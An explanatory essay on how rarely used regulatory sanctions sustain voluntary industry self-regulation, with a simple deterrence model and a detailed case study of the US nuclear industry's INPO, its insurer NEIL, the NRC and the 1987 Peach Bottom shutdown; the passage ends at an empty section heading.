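# How the Threat of Government Regulation Keeps Companies to Voluntary Industry Standards

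## Why a regulator that rarely punishes can still deter

In industry self-regulation, companies set their own standards, usually through a joint body such as a trade association, and check one another's compliance. The standards are voluntary in that no law required the companies to accept them. Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers, car makers, airlines and offshore oil companies have run such schemes, and since 2023 developers of the most capable AI models have made similar commitments. Government usually has some role. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, ranks these schemes by their independence from government and the legal force of their rules. They range from private codes to rules that a minister approves and a court will enforce.

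A company that trains more staff or stops production for repairs to meet a standard bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to the industry's reputation. Lenox (2003) explains in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that customers, campaigners and legislators can rarely tell a careful company from a careless one, so they tend to judge the industry as a whole. After the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the shares of other chemical companies fell too. Because every company benefits from the industry's reputation whether or not it helps maintain it, each has a reason to defect, that is, to break the standard or quietly neglect it while others keep to it. A company that defects is free-riding on the reputation its competitors maintain.

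The joint body has good reason to stop this but few ways to do so. Lenox describes groups that punished cheats harshly: New England lobster fishermen cut the buoys off the traps of neighbours who overfished, and the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracised members who broke their commercial code. A modern trade association cannot destroy a member's property, and competition law forbids companies to boycott a rival together. Fines raise similar legal concerns, and a member that dislikes its penalty can resign. In *Governance with/out Government*, Börzel (2010) likewise finds that business associations rarely have sanctions strong enough to hold members to a voluntary agreement. If companies nevertheless keep to a costly standard, something outside the association is probably helping, possibly government, customers, insurers or courts.

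### A condition for compliance

A backstop is a government power that officials or legislators can use if self-regulation fails. The threat can be individual, where the regulator punishes the company that breaks the standard, or collective, where one company's failure brings stricter rules or closure on the whole industry, including the companies that behaved well.

A regulator that "rarely punishes" is one that rarely uses the top sanction, the most severe penalty available, such as closing a plant or withdrawing a licence. An audit checks whether a company does what the standard requires, and peers, a hired third party or the government may carry it out. Audits can be constant even if the top sanction goes unused for decades. In the American nuclear industry, for example, an institute that the operators fund inspects plants routinely, while the government rarely orders a closure.

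A simple inequality brings these elements together. A company that weighs only money keeps the standard when

c ≤ d(s + pF) + ΔqL

The left side is what the company saves by defecting, and the right side is what it can expect to lose. The values below are hypothetical, and sums of money are in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Saving from defecting | 10 |
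| d | Chance that an audit detects the defection | 0.5 |
| s | The industry's own penalty | 0 |
| p | Chance that the regulator acts after an audit has detected the defection | 0.1 |
| F | Cost to the company of the regulator's sanction | 250 |
| Δq | Rise in the chance of industry-wide regulation caused by this one company | 0.01 |
| L | This company's loss from industry-wide regulation | 200 |

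Under the collective threat alone, a company that defects expects to lose ΔqL, or 0.01 × 200 = 2, but saves 10, so it defects. If the industry has twenty identical companies, one defection costs them 20 × 2 = 40 in total, four times what the defector saves. Each company therefore gains by breaking the standard, even though all twenty would be better off if they all kept it.

The collective threat works better where a few large companies dominate, because the failure of any one of them is more likely to bring on a law. If Δq were 5% instead of 1%, the threat would be worth 10, which would be just enough. Lenox cites a similar theoretical result by Segerson and Dawson, that some companies will sustain a scheme even while others free-ride, as long as membership costs them less than the regulation that would follow if the scheme collapsed.

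Adding the individual threat makes the company comply. With the values in the table, this threat is worth 0.5 × (0 + 0.1 × 250) = 12.5, which raises the total to 14.5. If the chance that the regulator acts falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the individual threat falls to 2.5 and the total to 4.5, and the company no longer complies. Compliance requires a chance above 0.064, or about one in sixteen. A regulator can therefore still deter if it withholds its top sanction for most detected breaches, but not if it does so for nearly all of them.

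Detection matters just as much. With p at 0.1, the company complies only if audits catch at least 32% of defections. A rarely used sanction therefore depends on frequent audits to deter companies. It also depends on the findings reaching the regulator. If an industry body keeps its audit reports secret, p may stay close to zero even when the audits catch every breach.

The inequality assumes that a company calculates whether to comply, and not every company does. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) repeats an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on experience at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The remaining 75% would probably comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. These figures are an official's impression rather than a measurement,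 but they suggest that a threat can also influence companies that are willing to comply as long as they aren't the only ones.

### Why the threat goes unused, and what makes it believable

In the inequality, p is the chance that the regulator acts *if* an audit has found a defection. When every company expects to lose more by defecting than it saves, none defects, and the regulator has nobody to punish. Suppose a hundred companies face the costs in the table. At p = 0.1, all of them comply and the regulator imposes no sanctions. At p = 0.02, all of them defect, audits catch about fifty, and the regulator punishes one, so the weaker threat leads to more punishment. Real companies make mistakes and misjudge the odds, so even a regulator they fear will meet some breaches, and how it responds affects other companies' estimates of p.

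For companies to believe a threat of punishment, the regulator must first have legal authority to impose the sanction on that company for that conduct. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on a study that sorted 96 Australian regulatory agencies by their enforcement behaviour. One group had enormous powers but never, or hardly ever, used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, the Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke a station's licence, and oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig at extraordinary cost. Ayres and Braithwaite named these agencies "benign big guns". They conceded that the data could not show whether such agencies achieved their goals better than others, so the study establishes only that an agency can combine great power with mild enforcement.

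A regulator also needs the capacity to use its formal powers. Börzel lists legal authority, money and staff, together with an administration that can coordinate them and enough independence to act against resistance. A regulator that lacks some of this capacity can partly make up for it by bluffing. Ayres and Braithwaite describe research by Keith Hawkins on British water pollution inspectors, who could rely only on trivial fines. The inspectors presented prosecution as the inevitable result of non-compliance and emphasized the humiliation of a court appearance more than the fine. Companies' own safety departments sometimes exaggerated the regulator's power too, because fear of the regulator strengthened their case for money and authority. But one determined company can destroy this image of power in court, and Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that it would last long in a country as litigious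 as the United States.

A capable regulator may still hesitate to act because of the consequences. Closing a plant interrupts supply and puts people out of work, and taking a television station off the air angers its viewers. A defeat in court may encourage other companies to resist. A drastic sanction can therefore deter less than a moderate one. Suppose F rises tenfold, to 2,500, but the regulator is now willing to act in only 0.2% of detected cases instead of 10%. The individual threat falls from 12.5 to 2.5, and the company defects. Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, also lowers p, without any change in the law. Ogus quotes a stronger form of this concern, that capture is present from the outset where an industry writes its own rules.

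The last requirement is restraint towards companies that comply. A threat deters a company by making its expected punishment higher if it defects than if it complies. If a company that keeps the standard still runs a 4% risk of the same sanction, its expected punishment is 10 even when it complies. Defection then adds only 2.5, and the threat fails just as it did when p fell to 0.02. The collective threat has the same weakness. If companies believe that a strict law is coming whatever they do, Δq is zero and the threat gives them no reason to comply.

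Restraint also helps because some managers comply for reasons other than fear of punishment. In Braithwaite's fieldwork on nursing homes, managers often agreed to costly improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted. They explained that the law required the improvements or that the inspector was right about the residents' interests. Treating such managers as cheats gave them a reason to resist. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore criticised the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration of the time, which imposed frequent small fines and had no heavy penalty in reserve. They thought this approach destroyed cooperation without gaining any of the benefits of tough enforcement.

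### The enforcement pyramid

To solve the problem of the unusable sanction, Ayres and Braithwaite propose a graduated set of responses that they call an enforcement pyramid. In their example, the wide base is persuasion, where most regulatory work takes place. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then moves up through a civil fine, criminal prosecution, and suspension of the company's licence, and finally revokes the licence. The regulator escalates only as far as it must and moves back down when the company reforms. Game theorists call this pattern tit-for-tat. A player cooperates first, retaliates if the other side defects, and forgives once the other side cooperates again.

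A ladder of penalties raises p. A regulator whose only penalty is revocation cannot use it against a minor breach, because neither the public nor the courts would accept it, and companies know this. A regulator with several intermediate penalties can usually find one that fits the offence and that it can realistically impose. Companies also have less reason to delay when each refusal brings a heavier penalty. If penalties stay the same however long a company holds out, a rational company will haggle, because haggling at least postpones its costs and may win concessions.

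A second pyramid applies to the industry as a whole and divides the collective threat into steps. Self-regulation forms the base. The next level is enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules and the government approves them and enforces them if the company does not. The third level is ordinary government rules with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and the top level is government rules with automatic punishment. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* gives trade associations a central part in this pyramid. Companies often follow an association's advice to cooperate with a requirement, because the requirement's failure could provoke a political backlash and more intrusive regulation for all of them.

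Both works also make the bolder claim that the more severe the sanction at the peak, the more business a regulator can settle by persuasion at the base. Braithwaite offered this tentatively and said it needed fieldwork. Later evidence supports part of it. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) built a statistical model of American air pollution enforcement, in which plants with serious violations can receive a high-priority status that is costly to most of them. They estimated that without this escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher if fines stayed at the same level, or fines would have to be 519% higher to hold damage constant. This is good evidence for escalating sanctions, but weaker evidence for the effect of a peak that nobody ever reaches, since plants in this system do pay fines and do receive the high-priority status.

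Greater severity does not always help. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* rejects the big-gun idea as a general theory of social control because violence at the peak tends to be counterproductive. The argument draws on struggles against political regimes, in which nonviolent resistance has succeeded twice as often as armed struggle, so it applies only loosely to fines and licences.

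### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists call the influence of a government power that stays in the background the "shadow of hierarchy", where "hierarchy" means the authority of legislatures and executives to impose decisions. Héritier and Lehmkuhl's *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* describes how legislators can threaten to pass an adverse law unless companies change their behaviour. The companies' response depends on how likely they think the law is and what form they expect it to take. The shadow of hierarchy can also include inducements, such as official recognition of a private standard.

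A threat of government action is implicit when companies know that the government could act but nobody has announced action against a particular company. It becomes explicit when officials warn named companies that they will inspect, punish or regulate them unless they act. American air pollution records allow a comparison between such warnings and ordinary inspections. Companies may also adopt a voluntary standard before anyone has threatened them, to make a stricter law less likely. This strategy is called forestalling, and economists have modelled it for pollution.

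Börzel, who takes the concept from work by Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf in the 1990s, explains how the shadow of hierarchy works before and after an agreement. The prospect of an imposed rule makes companies readier to make concessions to reach an agreement, and the prospect of intervention then discourages them from going back on it. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, found support for both effects in European environmental agreements. The threat of legislation prompted the paper and PVC industries to regulate themselves, and at least a weak threat from government was still needed for them to carry out their promises, as monitoring by campaign groups was not enough.

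Börzel therefore concludes that a government too weak to regulate an industry has the greatest need for self-regulation but is least able to make the threat of regulation that self-regulation depends on. A strong government can make that threat but has less need of the industry's help. Héritier and Lehmkuhl expect control to weaken as a field becomes more technically complex, so even a capable state could face the same problem where its officials lack the expertise to oversee a new technology.

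### When nothing happens

A backstop that works rarely has to punish anyone, so its effect is hard to establish from the record of sanctions. If p is 0.1, all of the hundred companies with the costs in the table comply, and the regulator punishes nobody. If p is zero, they all defect, and the regulator still punishes nobody. If carelessness would lose a company more in customers and insurance than it saves, c is negative, and all the companies would comply even without a regulator, so again there would be no sanctions.

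Audits can reveal that a regulator never acts on violations, because they will show many companies breaking the standard. But when audits show good compliance and no one is punished, the threat may be working, or the companies might have complied without it. To tell which, a researcher needs to compare compliance before and after the threat appears, strengthens or disappears while other conditions stay much the same, or compare companies that face the threat with companies that don't. It helps a little if executives say they feared regulation, although they may also find it convenient to say so.

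Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, found a case whose timing contradicts the usual theory. In the 1990s, European companies that combined rail and road transport began working towards a common freight container, and in May 1997 they reached a preliminary agreement on its design. In 2003 the European Commission proposed to recognise the design officially and hinted at further legislation to spread its use. The industry took the hint seriously because the Commission had broad powers over transport and a reputation for imposing rules. The standard-setting then began to fail. Meyer argues that the threat had opened a technical process to political conflict.

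The case shows that self-regulation can make progress before any threat appears, and that a credible threat does not guarantee success. It is less certain how far this applies to safety standards. Shipping lines, canal operators, road hauliers and railways wanted different containers, so a hint that one design might become compulsory made the choice of design matter more. With a safety standard, the main difficulty is more often that companies agree on the rule and then have a reason to cheat. The Commission also refused to explain what it would do next, which left companies unsure what they could gain by cooperating.

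## How American nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979 the reactor core in Unit Two of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. That April and May, electric utility executives began planning a joint body to examine how safely each company ran its reactors, and in December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In March 1980 its chairman, William S. Lee of Duke Power, explained the reasons to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. According to the NRC's transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), Lee admitted that the industry had equated safety with obeying the regulations and had learned that this was a mistake.

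The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, reached the same view. It wanted strict government standards but warned that meeting them would not guarantee safety, so it also asked the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" for management, quality assurance and operating procedures. Independent evaluators would check each plant against these standards. The commission suggested the new institute as one body that could do this.

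The Kemeny Commission did not want the industry's standards to replace the government's. It found serious inadequacies in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing and enforcement, and evidence that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. Both the NRC and the industry therefore began to change after 1979, which makes it hard to say how much of the later improvement came from INPO.

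Not all chief executives saw the need for an institute at first. According to an NRC record of a 1979 meeting, the organisers still had to convince some 250 of them and planned regional meetings to do it. The *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* assured utilities that INPO would help them to help themselves and leave management to them. By March 1980, 54 of about 64 eligible companies had paid their share of an $11 million budget, and none had refused. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, attributes part of its success to an ultimatum that made membership mandatory. Ellis also mentions that utilities were regional companies that competed little and had few trade secrets to protect from one another. Every company with a licence to run an American nuclear plant has belonged to INPO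 continuously, so none can free-ride from outside.

Price regulation probably helped too. State regulators set electricity prices based on utilities' costs, and the Kemeny Commission urged the regulators to consider safety spending. A utility that could pass this spending on to its customers gained less by skimping on safety than a company in a competitive market would.

### From the plant visit to the grade

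INPO's first evaluation teams had six to eight members, who were expected to spend a week or two at a plant. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill wanted the oil industry to create something similar to INPO's inspections, so its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) described them in detail. By 2010 a typical team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were utility employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who joined for one inspection and could not work for the company under review. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years.

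An evaluation took five to six weeks. The team spent the first two weeks analysing data that the plant had sent in advance, and the next two at the site examining operations, maintenance, engineering and less tangible matters, such as whether the plant learned from its mistakes. Team members watched control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, observed real startups and shutdowns. They then took a week to review their findings and write the report, and perhaps another to go through it with INPO's president.

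The evaluators judge a plant against standards that INPO writes with the industry's help and that go beyond federal requirements. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, told the NRC in 1980 that the standards would represent the best performance found at any plant, rather than a minimum. Each utility decides how to meet them, and INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want managers to treat safety as ticking boxes.

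INPO borrows staff from the utilities, which gives it expertise that government agencies struggle to afford. The borrowed employees also return to their own plants with what they have learned at others. But the arrangement could encourage leniency, since an evaluator's own plant may be reviewed the next year. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has asked whether an industry-funded institute can be impartial.

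INPO has since changed the routine, as it described in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Full reviews by teams of 18 to 25 people now alternate with smaller visits, whose size depends on how well the plant is doing. Between visits, INPO staff monitor plant data for early signs of decline.

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. In 2010, according to the oil spill commission, about 40% of the grades were 1, between 40% and 50% were 2, and most of the rest were 3 or 4. A grade of 5 means operating problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had last given one in the late 1980s.

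### The closed meeting

INPO holds a conference for chief executives each year, usually in November. Its president takes the heads of the member utilities into a private room and shows them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain the result immediately. At the larger dinner, which other guests also attend, the president announces only the plants that earned a 1.

*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes one chief executive's account of an early version of this session. The leaders of the best plants would "puff up", while those with ratings of four and five grew uneasy during a frank discussion of their problems. The executive called it "management by embarrassment". In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), another industry figure said that when INPO's chief executive calls, "you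 call him back immediately."

These accounts come from people with an interest in praising the system, but they agree on why the meeting is effective. A chief executive can increase a plant's budget or replace its managers, which a plant manager often cannot. The others at the meeting know the business well enough to recognise a weak excuse, and they have reason to care about the answer because an accident at one company's plant could hurt them all. They can shame an executive whose plant is struggling, but they can also lend the plant staff.

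INPO continues to press poor performers after the meeting. Each plant must document how it will correct the problems evaluators found, and INPO checks whether it has done so. Under a policy it revised in 2021, INPO places companies and plants under Monitoring, Augmented Monitoring or Full Monitoring. Those under Full Monitoring need a recovery plan that includes outside assistance. If a company is unresponsive, INPO's chief executive approaches its chief executive and then, if necessary, its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. These escalating steps resemble the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed for regulators, except that INPO has no legal power at the top. In the late 1980s, industry pressure and an NRC shutdown order together forced out several executives over the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

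### The insurer

A company that left INPO could also lose its insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it insures, covers damage at a plant, decontamination, and some of the cost of replacement electricity when a reactor is out of service.

The industry planned this connection from the beginning. At the March 1980 meeting, INPO's leaders told the NRC that they expected to eventually certify which companies were eligible for the insurance. They said the proposed cover would start six months after an accident and pay $2 million a week for a year, then $1 million a week for a second year, for a total of about $156 million. The estimated premium was $1.7 million a year for each reactor. INPO's dues were much smaller. Under its formula, a company with a single reactor would have owed a little under $100,000.

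NEIL later began to set premiums partly by INPO grade, so that plants with top grades pay less. NEIL also requires each licence holder to be an active member of INPO or to show how it will achieve equivalent oversight. When the oil spill commission wrote its report, no company had tried the alternative to membership, and the commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from a company that left INPO. The commission wrote that NEIL could view the ratings at INPO's office but received no copies, whereas INPO's 2025 account states that members have authorised INPO to give NEIL copies of the evaluation reports.

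NEIL gives the industry a penalty that most trade associations lack, because an insurer can charge more for a greater risk as part of its ordinary business. In the inequality used earlier, this makes the industry's own penalty, *s*, greater than zero. The commission called the financial incentive "tremendous" but gave no figure for the difference in premiums, so it is hard to tell how much a utility would save by improving its grade.

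### Why INPO made its reports confidential

Wilkinson told the NRC in 1980 that he expected evaluation results to become part of the public record. INPO at first circulated its reports throughout the industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Joseph Rees read dozens of them, and in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO's first years, he described language so careful and diplomatic that INPO's officials seemed to be holding back criticism. He attributed this to the chief executives, INPO's most powerful constituency, who were nervous about the risks of such reports.

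INPO therefore began to send each report only to the plant's owner, including the chief executive. Its officials defended the policy to Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which recorded their reasons in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). They expected plant staff to be less candid if outsiders could read the findings. They also thought that a utility facing public criticism would become defensive and aim only to meet legal requirements, and that publication would turn INPO into a kind of regulator.

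The industry had its own reasons to avoid publicity, but the cautious wording of the early reports supports INPO's argument for secrecy. Secrecy probably raised *d* in the inequality, the chance that an audit detects a breach, by helping evaluators find problems and describe them honestly. It also prevented neighbours, customers and investors from applying pressure, because they could not tell a plant rated 1 from a plant rated 4. Secrecy could also lower *p*, the chance that the regulator acts on what an audit finds. How far it did so depended on what the NRC could learn about INPO's work.

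### What the regulator sees and does

The NRC holds all the legal power. It writes the safety regulations, grants operating licences, inspects plants, issues notices of violation and imposes fines. INPO can press a company to shut a reactor, but Taylor and Wolak point out that only the NRC can order it. The agency had about 4,000 employees when they wrote, ten times as many as INPO, and it stations resident inspectors at the plants.

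Memorandums of agreement that are not legally binding set out how the NRC and INPO share information. The rules for the NRC's resident inspectors became stricter in August 1990, after a congressional subcommittee complained that the NRC had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire without reviewing certain INPO reports about it. Under the rules GAO recorded in 1991, resident inspectors had to read every INPO evaluation of their plant promptly and record that they had done so. They also had to compare its findings with the NRC's own and make sure that the utility had reported any significant safety problem. They could not take the report away, copy it or use it as a basis for regulatory action.

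A bad INPO grade doesn't lead directly to a fine, but the regulator can still learn of serious problems in other ways. The law requires utilities to report significant violations and deficiencies. If INPO learns that a company has broken a federal regulation, it tells the company's managers. If they don't report the violation, INPO must make sure the NRC is informed. The two bodies also meet to discuss trends, and NRC staff may observe an INPO evaluation if the utility agrees.

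Much of what INPO criticises is legal, however. A plant can satisfy every regulation and still fall short of the best in the industry, and the NRC then generally has no violation to punish. Companies answer mainly to their peers and their insurer for performance above the legal minimum. Training is a partial exception. A 1993 federal rule requires plants to train their staff properly. An independent body, the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, accredits training programmes within INPO's system, and the NRC recognises that its standards meet this requirement.

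### The audit of 1991

By 1990 some members of Congress suspected that the NRC was leaving part of its work to INPO, and two of them asked GAO to investigate. GAO examined the NRC's files, interviewed officials at both the NRC and INPO, and found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

The NRC had relied on INPO to some extent before, though. In the early 1980s it sent special teams of six to ten experienced inspectors to examine how plants were managed, and partly to judge how well INPO was doing. It carried out ten of these inspections in 1981 but cut the number to between three and six the next year, partly because its staff thought INPO's evaluations were similar and more comprehensive. The NRC made about 6,000 inspections a year, so the cut was small, but it reduced one of the agency's independent checks on INPO because INPO seemed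 to be doing well.

GAO also found a problem with public warnings. When the NRC learns of a fault that might affect several plants, it can send their operators an information notice, which the public can read. INPO sends its members similar warnings in confidence. Over two years, the NRC issued about 180 notices but decided against about 12 others because INPO had already alerted the industry. One of those 12 cases concerned a type of pressure-relief valve that operators had set wrongly at three plants.

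The operators had received the warnings, and the public could still find many of the underlying facts in the incident reports that utilities must file. But the public could not see the NRC's judgement that a fault at one plant might matter at others. GAO recommended that the agency issue its notices even if INPO had already covered the same problem.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, was much harsher in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996). The title comes from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure and essentially left the industry to regulate itself. GAO had examined the narrower question of whether the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections, so it could clear the agency of that without showing that the NRC's inspections and penalties were strict enough.

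### Hostages with a regulator behind them

After Three Mile Island, nuclear executives feared that another accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country. Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told other executives that each licence holder was "a hostage of every other licensee", a phrase that gave Rees's book its title. Taylor and Wolak add that the threat of closure was believable because other fuels can produce electricity. By contrast, they say, governments are reluctant to punish the whole financial sector after a banking crisis because the economy depends on it.

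Rees called the resulting system "communitarian regulation" and considered it remarkably effective, but did not think the companies could discipline one another without the state. In Rees's account, peer pressure works because the NRC can close a plant. An executive who can ignore the disapproval of colleagues still has to reckon with the agency, and executives take INPO's warnings more seriously because they know this. The NRC is also part of the reason the companies are hostages to one another, since an accident at one plant could lead the government to restrict every operator.

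The fear of a shared disaster might not be enough by itself, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an accident would cost a company $5 billion, including the loss of its other reactors, and postponing a repair raises the chance of one by 1 in 10,000. Postponing the repair then adds $500,000 to the company's expected losses. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $50 a megawatt-hour takes in $1.2 million a day. If the repair requires a day's shutdown, a company that considers only money may prefer to postpone it, even though an accident would be ruinous for the whole industry. An individual penalty from the NRC or the insurer can change that decision.

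The main difficulty for Rees's argument is that critics considered the NRC weak in the 1980s, when INPO was establishing itself. If they were right, either peer pressure worked with only a weak regulator behind it, or executives feared a political decision to abandon nuclear power more than they feared the NRC. However, the NRC did order the shutdown at Peach Bottom in that decade, so its most severe penalty was a real threat. Utilities also met standards that went beyond the law and carried no NRC penalty, which suggests that peer pressure and insurance had some influence of their own. Ellis, despite having led INPO, concluded that self-regulation was "not perfect and not sufficient".

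### How much better the plants became, and why

American reactors have become far more reliable. Taylor and Wolak report that the reactors' average capacity factor, the share of maximum possible output they actually produced, rose from below 50% in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. According to the NRC's national report, the median plant's capability factor, a closely related measure, was above 93% at the end of 2024.

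Unplanned shutdowns also became less frequent. Taylor and Wolak cite a statistical study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), which estimated that a running reactor's risk of an unplanned outage had been falling before Three Mile Island and fell faster afterwards, with the largest reductions at the plants that had been most prone to outages. The oil spill commission reported that what it called collective radiation accident rates had fallen sixfold since the 1980s. In January 2025 INPO said workers' collective radiation dose was near its all-time low.

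Some trends are unfavourable. Automatic emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO wants to halve the number of consequential events from its 2021 level, but acknowledges that this is proving difficult.

INPO was one of several influences on these results, and every operator joined it, so there is no group of American plants outside the system to compare with its members. Taylor and Wolak give INPO considerable credit but describe four other changes that could also have improved performance:

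| Change | What happened | How it could improve performance |
|---|---|---|
| NRC reform | The agency changed its oversight after Three Mile Island | Stricter supervision and more standard procedures |
| Consolidation of ownership | The number of companies operating plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012 | Experienced operators could apply the same methods at many plants |
| Price incentives | From the late 1980s, some state regulators rewarded plants for producing more | Owners earned more by avoiding outages |
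| Electricity markets | Many plants began to sell power at market prices | Each hour of operation could bring a large profit |

Mergers and wholesale markets cannot explain much of the fall in outages that David and colleagues found, because they published their study before most of the mergers and before wholesale markets had spread. INPO and NRC reform remain plausible causes, but both followed the same accident, so their effects cannot be separated by date. The worst plants improved greatly, as one would expect if INPO concentrated on poor performers, but the NRC also had reason to watch those plants closely, and unusually bad results often improve somewhat by chance.

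Later gains are harder to credit to INPO alone. Its own index of plant performance, which combines output with safety indicators such as emergency shutdowns, almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. By then INPO was more than fifteen years old, and mergers and electricity markets were changing the industry. Taylor and Wolak cite studies that found modest increases in capacity factors at plants that sold into these markets.

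A high capacity factor is also an imperfect sign of safety. Frequent breakdowns lower it, but so does stopping a reactor to investigate a possible fault. Taylor and Wolak warn that high electricity prices could tempt owners to keep running a reactor they would otherwise have shut down. In Texas in the summer of 2011, prices reached $3,000 a megawatt-hour, while a nuclear plant's variable costs were about $15. At that price, the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor would have given up almost $3 million for each hour it stood idle.

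## Three tests of the nuclear arrangement: Peach Bottom, Davis-Besse and the new reactor companies

Industry averages cannot show whether INPO and the NRC can correct a company that resists them. Philadelphia Electric resisted for more than two years at Peach Bottom, its plant with two working reactors in southern Pennsylvania. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a private letter to the company's board. Philadelphia Electric's president and chief operating officer, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC at INPO's request. Outsiders can therefore follow INPO's dealings with a failing member almost month by month, which INPO's confidentiality rules normally prevent.

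### Peach Bottom: the warnings

INPO's evaluators found clear evidence of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984. Many of the problems had appeared in their earlier reports. Plant managers seemed reluctant to enforce high standards because they expected head office to overrule them. INPO told the chief executive and Austin about its concerns at the end of the visit. It held the next evaluation early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5, its lowest grade. Pate followed up with letters, a progress check and a private meeting with the two executives about operators who had mishandled control rods, which regulate a reactor's power.

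The NRC was pressing the same executives. According to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), an inspector saw an operator apparently asleep on duty in June 1985, and the agency called the company in to discuss it. A year later the NRC criticised complacency about procedures at the plant and proposed a fine. It had already imposed three for violations that involved staff errors. The NRC's top staff official wrote to the company's chief executive, and in November 1986 the NRC's chairman met the chief executive privately.

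Philadelphia Electric responded with an improvement programme in 1985 and a more comprehensive one in 1986, and INPO raised the plant's grade to 4 that autumn. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric, which had designed the reactors, and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented these outsiders. The engineers told the company's managers how the operators were behaving, and when that changed nothing, they told the NRC.

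On 24 March 1987 the agency's regional office received information that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The agency confirmed this in the first stage of an investigation and ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March. Witnesses later told the company's own investigators about rubber-band fights, video games, an occasion when only one person was in the control room while the reactors were running, and another when everyone there was asleep.

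### The fight over the recovery plan

In April 1987 the chief executive asked INPO for help, and INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The company sent its plan to the NRC in August without properly reviewing it with the panel first. In the plan, the company mostly blamed the plant's managers, its training of new operators and its outdated culture. It faulted head office only for being slow to recognise how serious the problems had become.

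Pate told a committee of the board that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed, and that any improvements were unlikely to last. The industry panel agreed and told the executives so. A senior NRC official then called a panel member to complain that the plan blamed the operators for everything.

The executives argued that Limerick, the company's other nuclear plant, was doing well, so the fault must lie at Peach Bottom. Pate replied that Limerick was the exception, because utilities usually staff a new plant with their best people. In September Austin told Pate that a consultant had traced the problems to the plant alone. The next day the consultant's president told Pate that the problems originated in the corporate organisation, and that the company had known of this conclusion for weeks.

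INPO gave the plant another 5 that month. When its team presented further problems in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why the team was raising them when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation until Pate insisted.

In a letter of January 1988, Pate asked the board to act where the executives had not. Pate pointed out that the company had removed shift supervisors and the plant manager but had apparently held nobody at head office accountable. Pate warned that the operators would conclude that they were scapegoats, and that operators at other companies would think so too. Pate also wanted copies sent to the NRC's chairman, the utilities that co-owned the plant, and the industry's insurer, NEIL.

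The chief executive and Austin retired in March 1988. In April their successors submitted a revised plan, which the NRC described as a response to both the change of management and some of INPO's recommendations. In August the agency took action against the company and the operators, and in April 1989 the commissioners voted 3–0 to let the plant restart.

The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. This covered modifications to the plant, replacement electricity and the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest the NRC had imposed. The whole fine equalled only 0.5% of that total, so the closure was by far the heavier penalty.

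The NRC wrote that the shutdown should have sent a clear message to every licence holder, and that the fine would add to the deterrent. It was more lenient with individual operators. It fined most of them but let them keep their licences, because they had retrained and admitted their conduct, and because their managers bore much of the responsibility.

### Who disciplined whom

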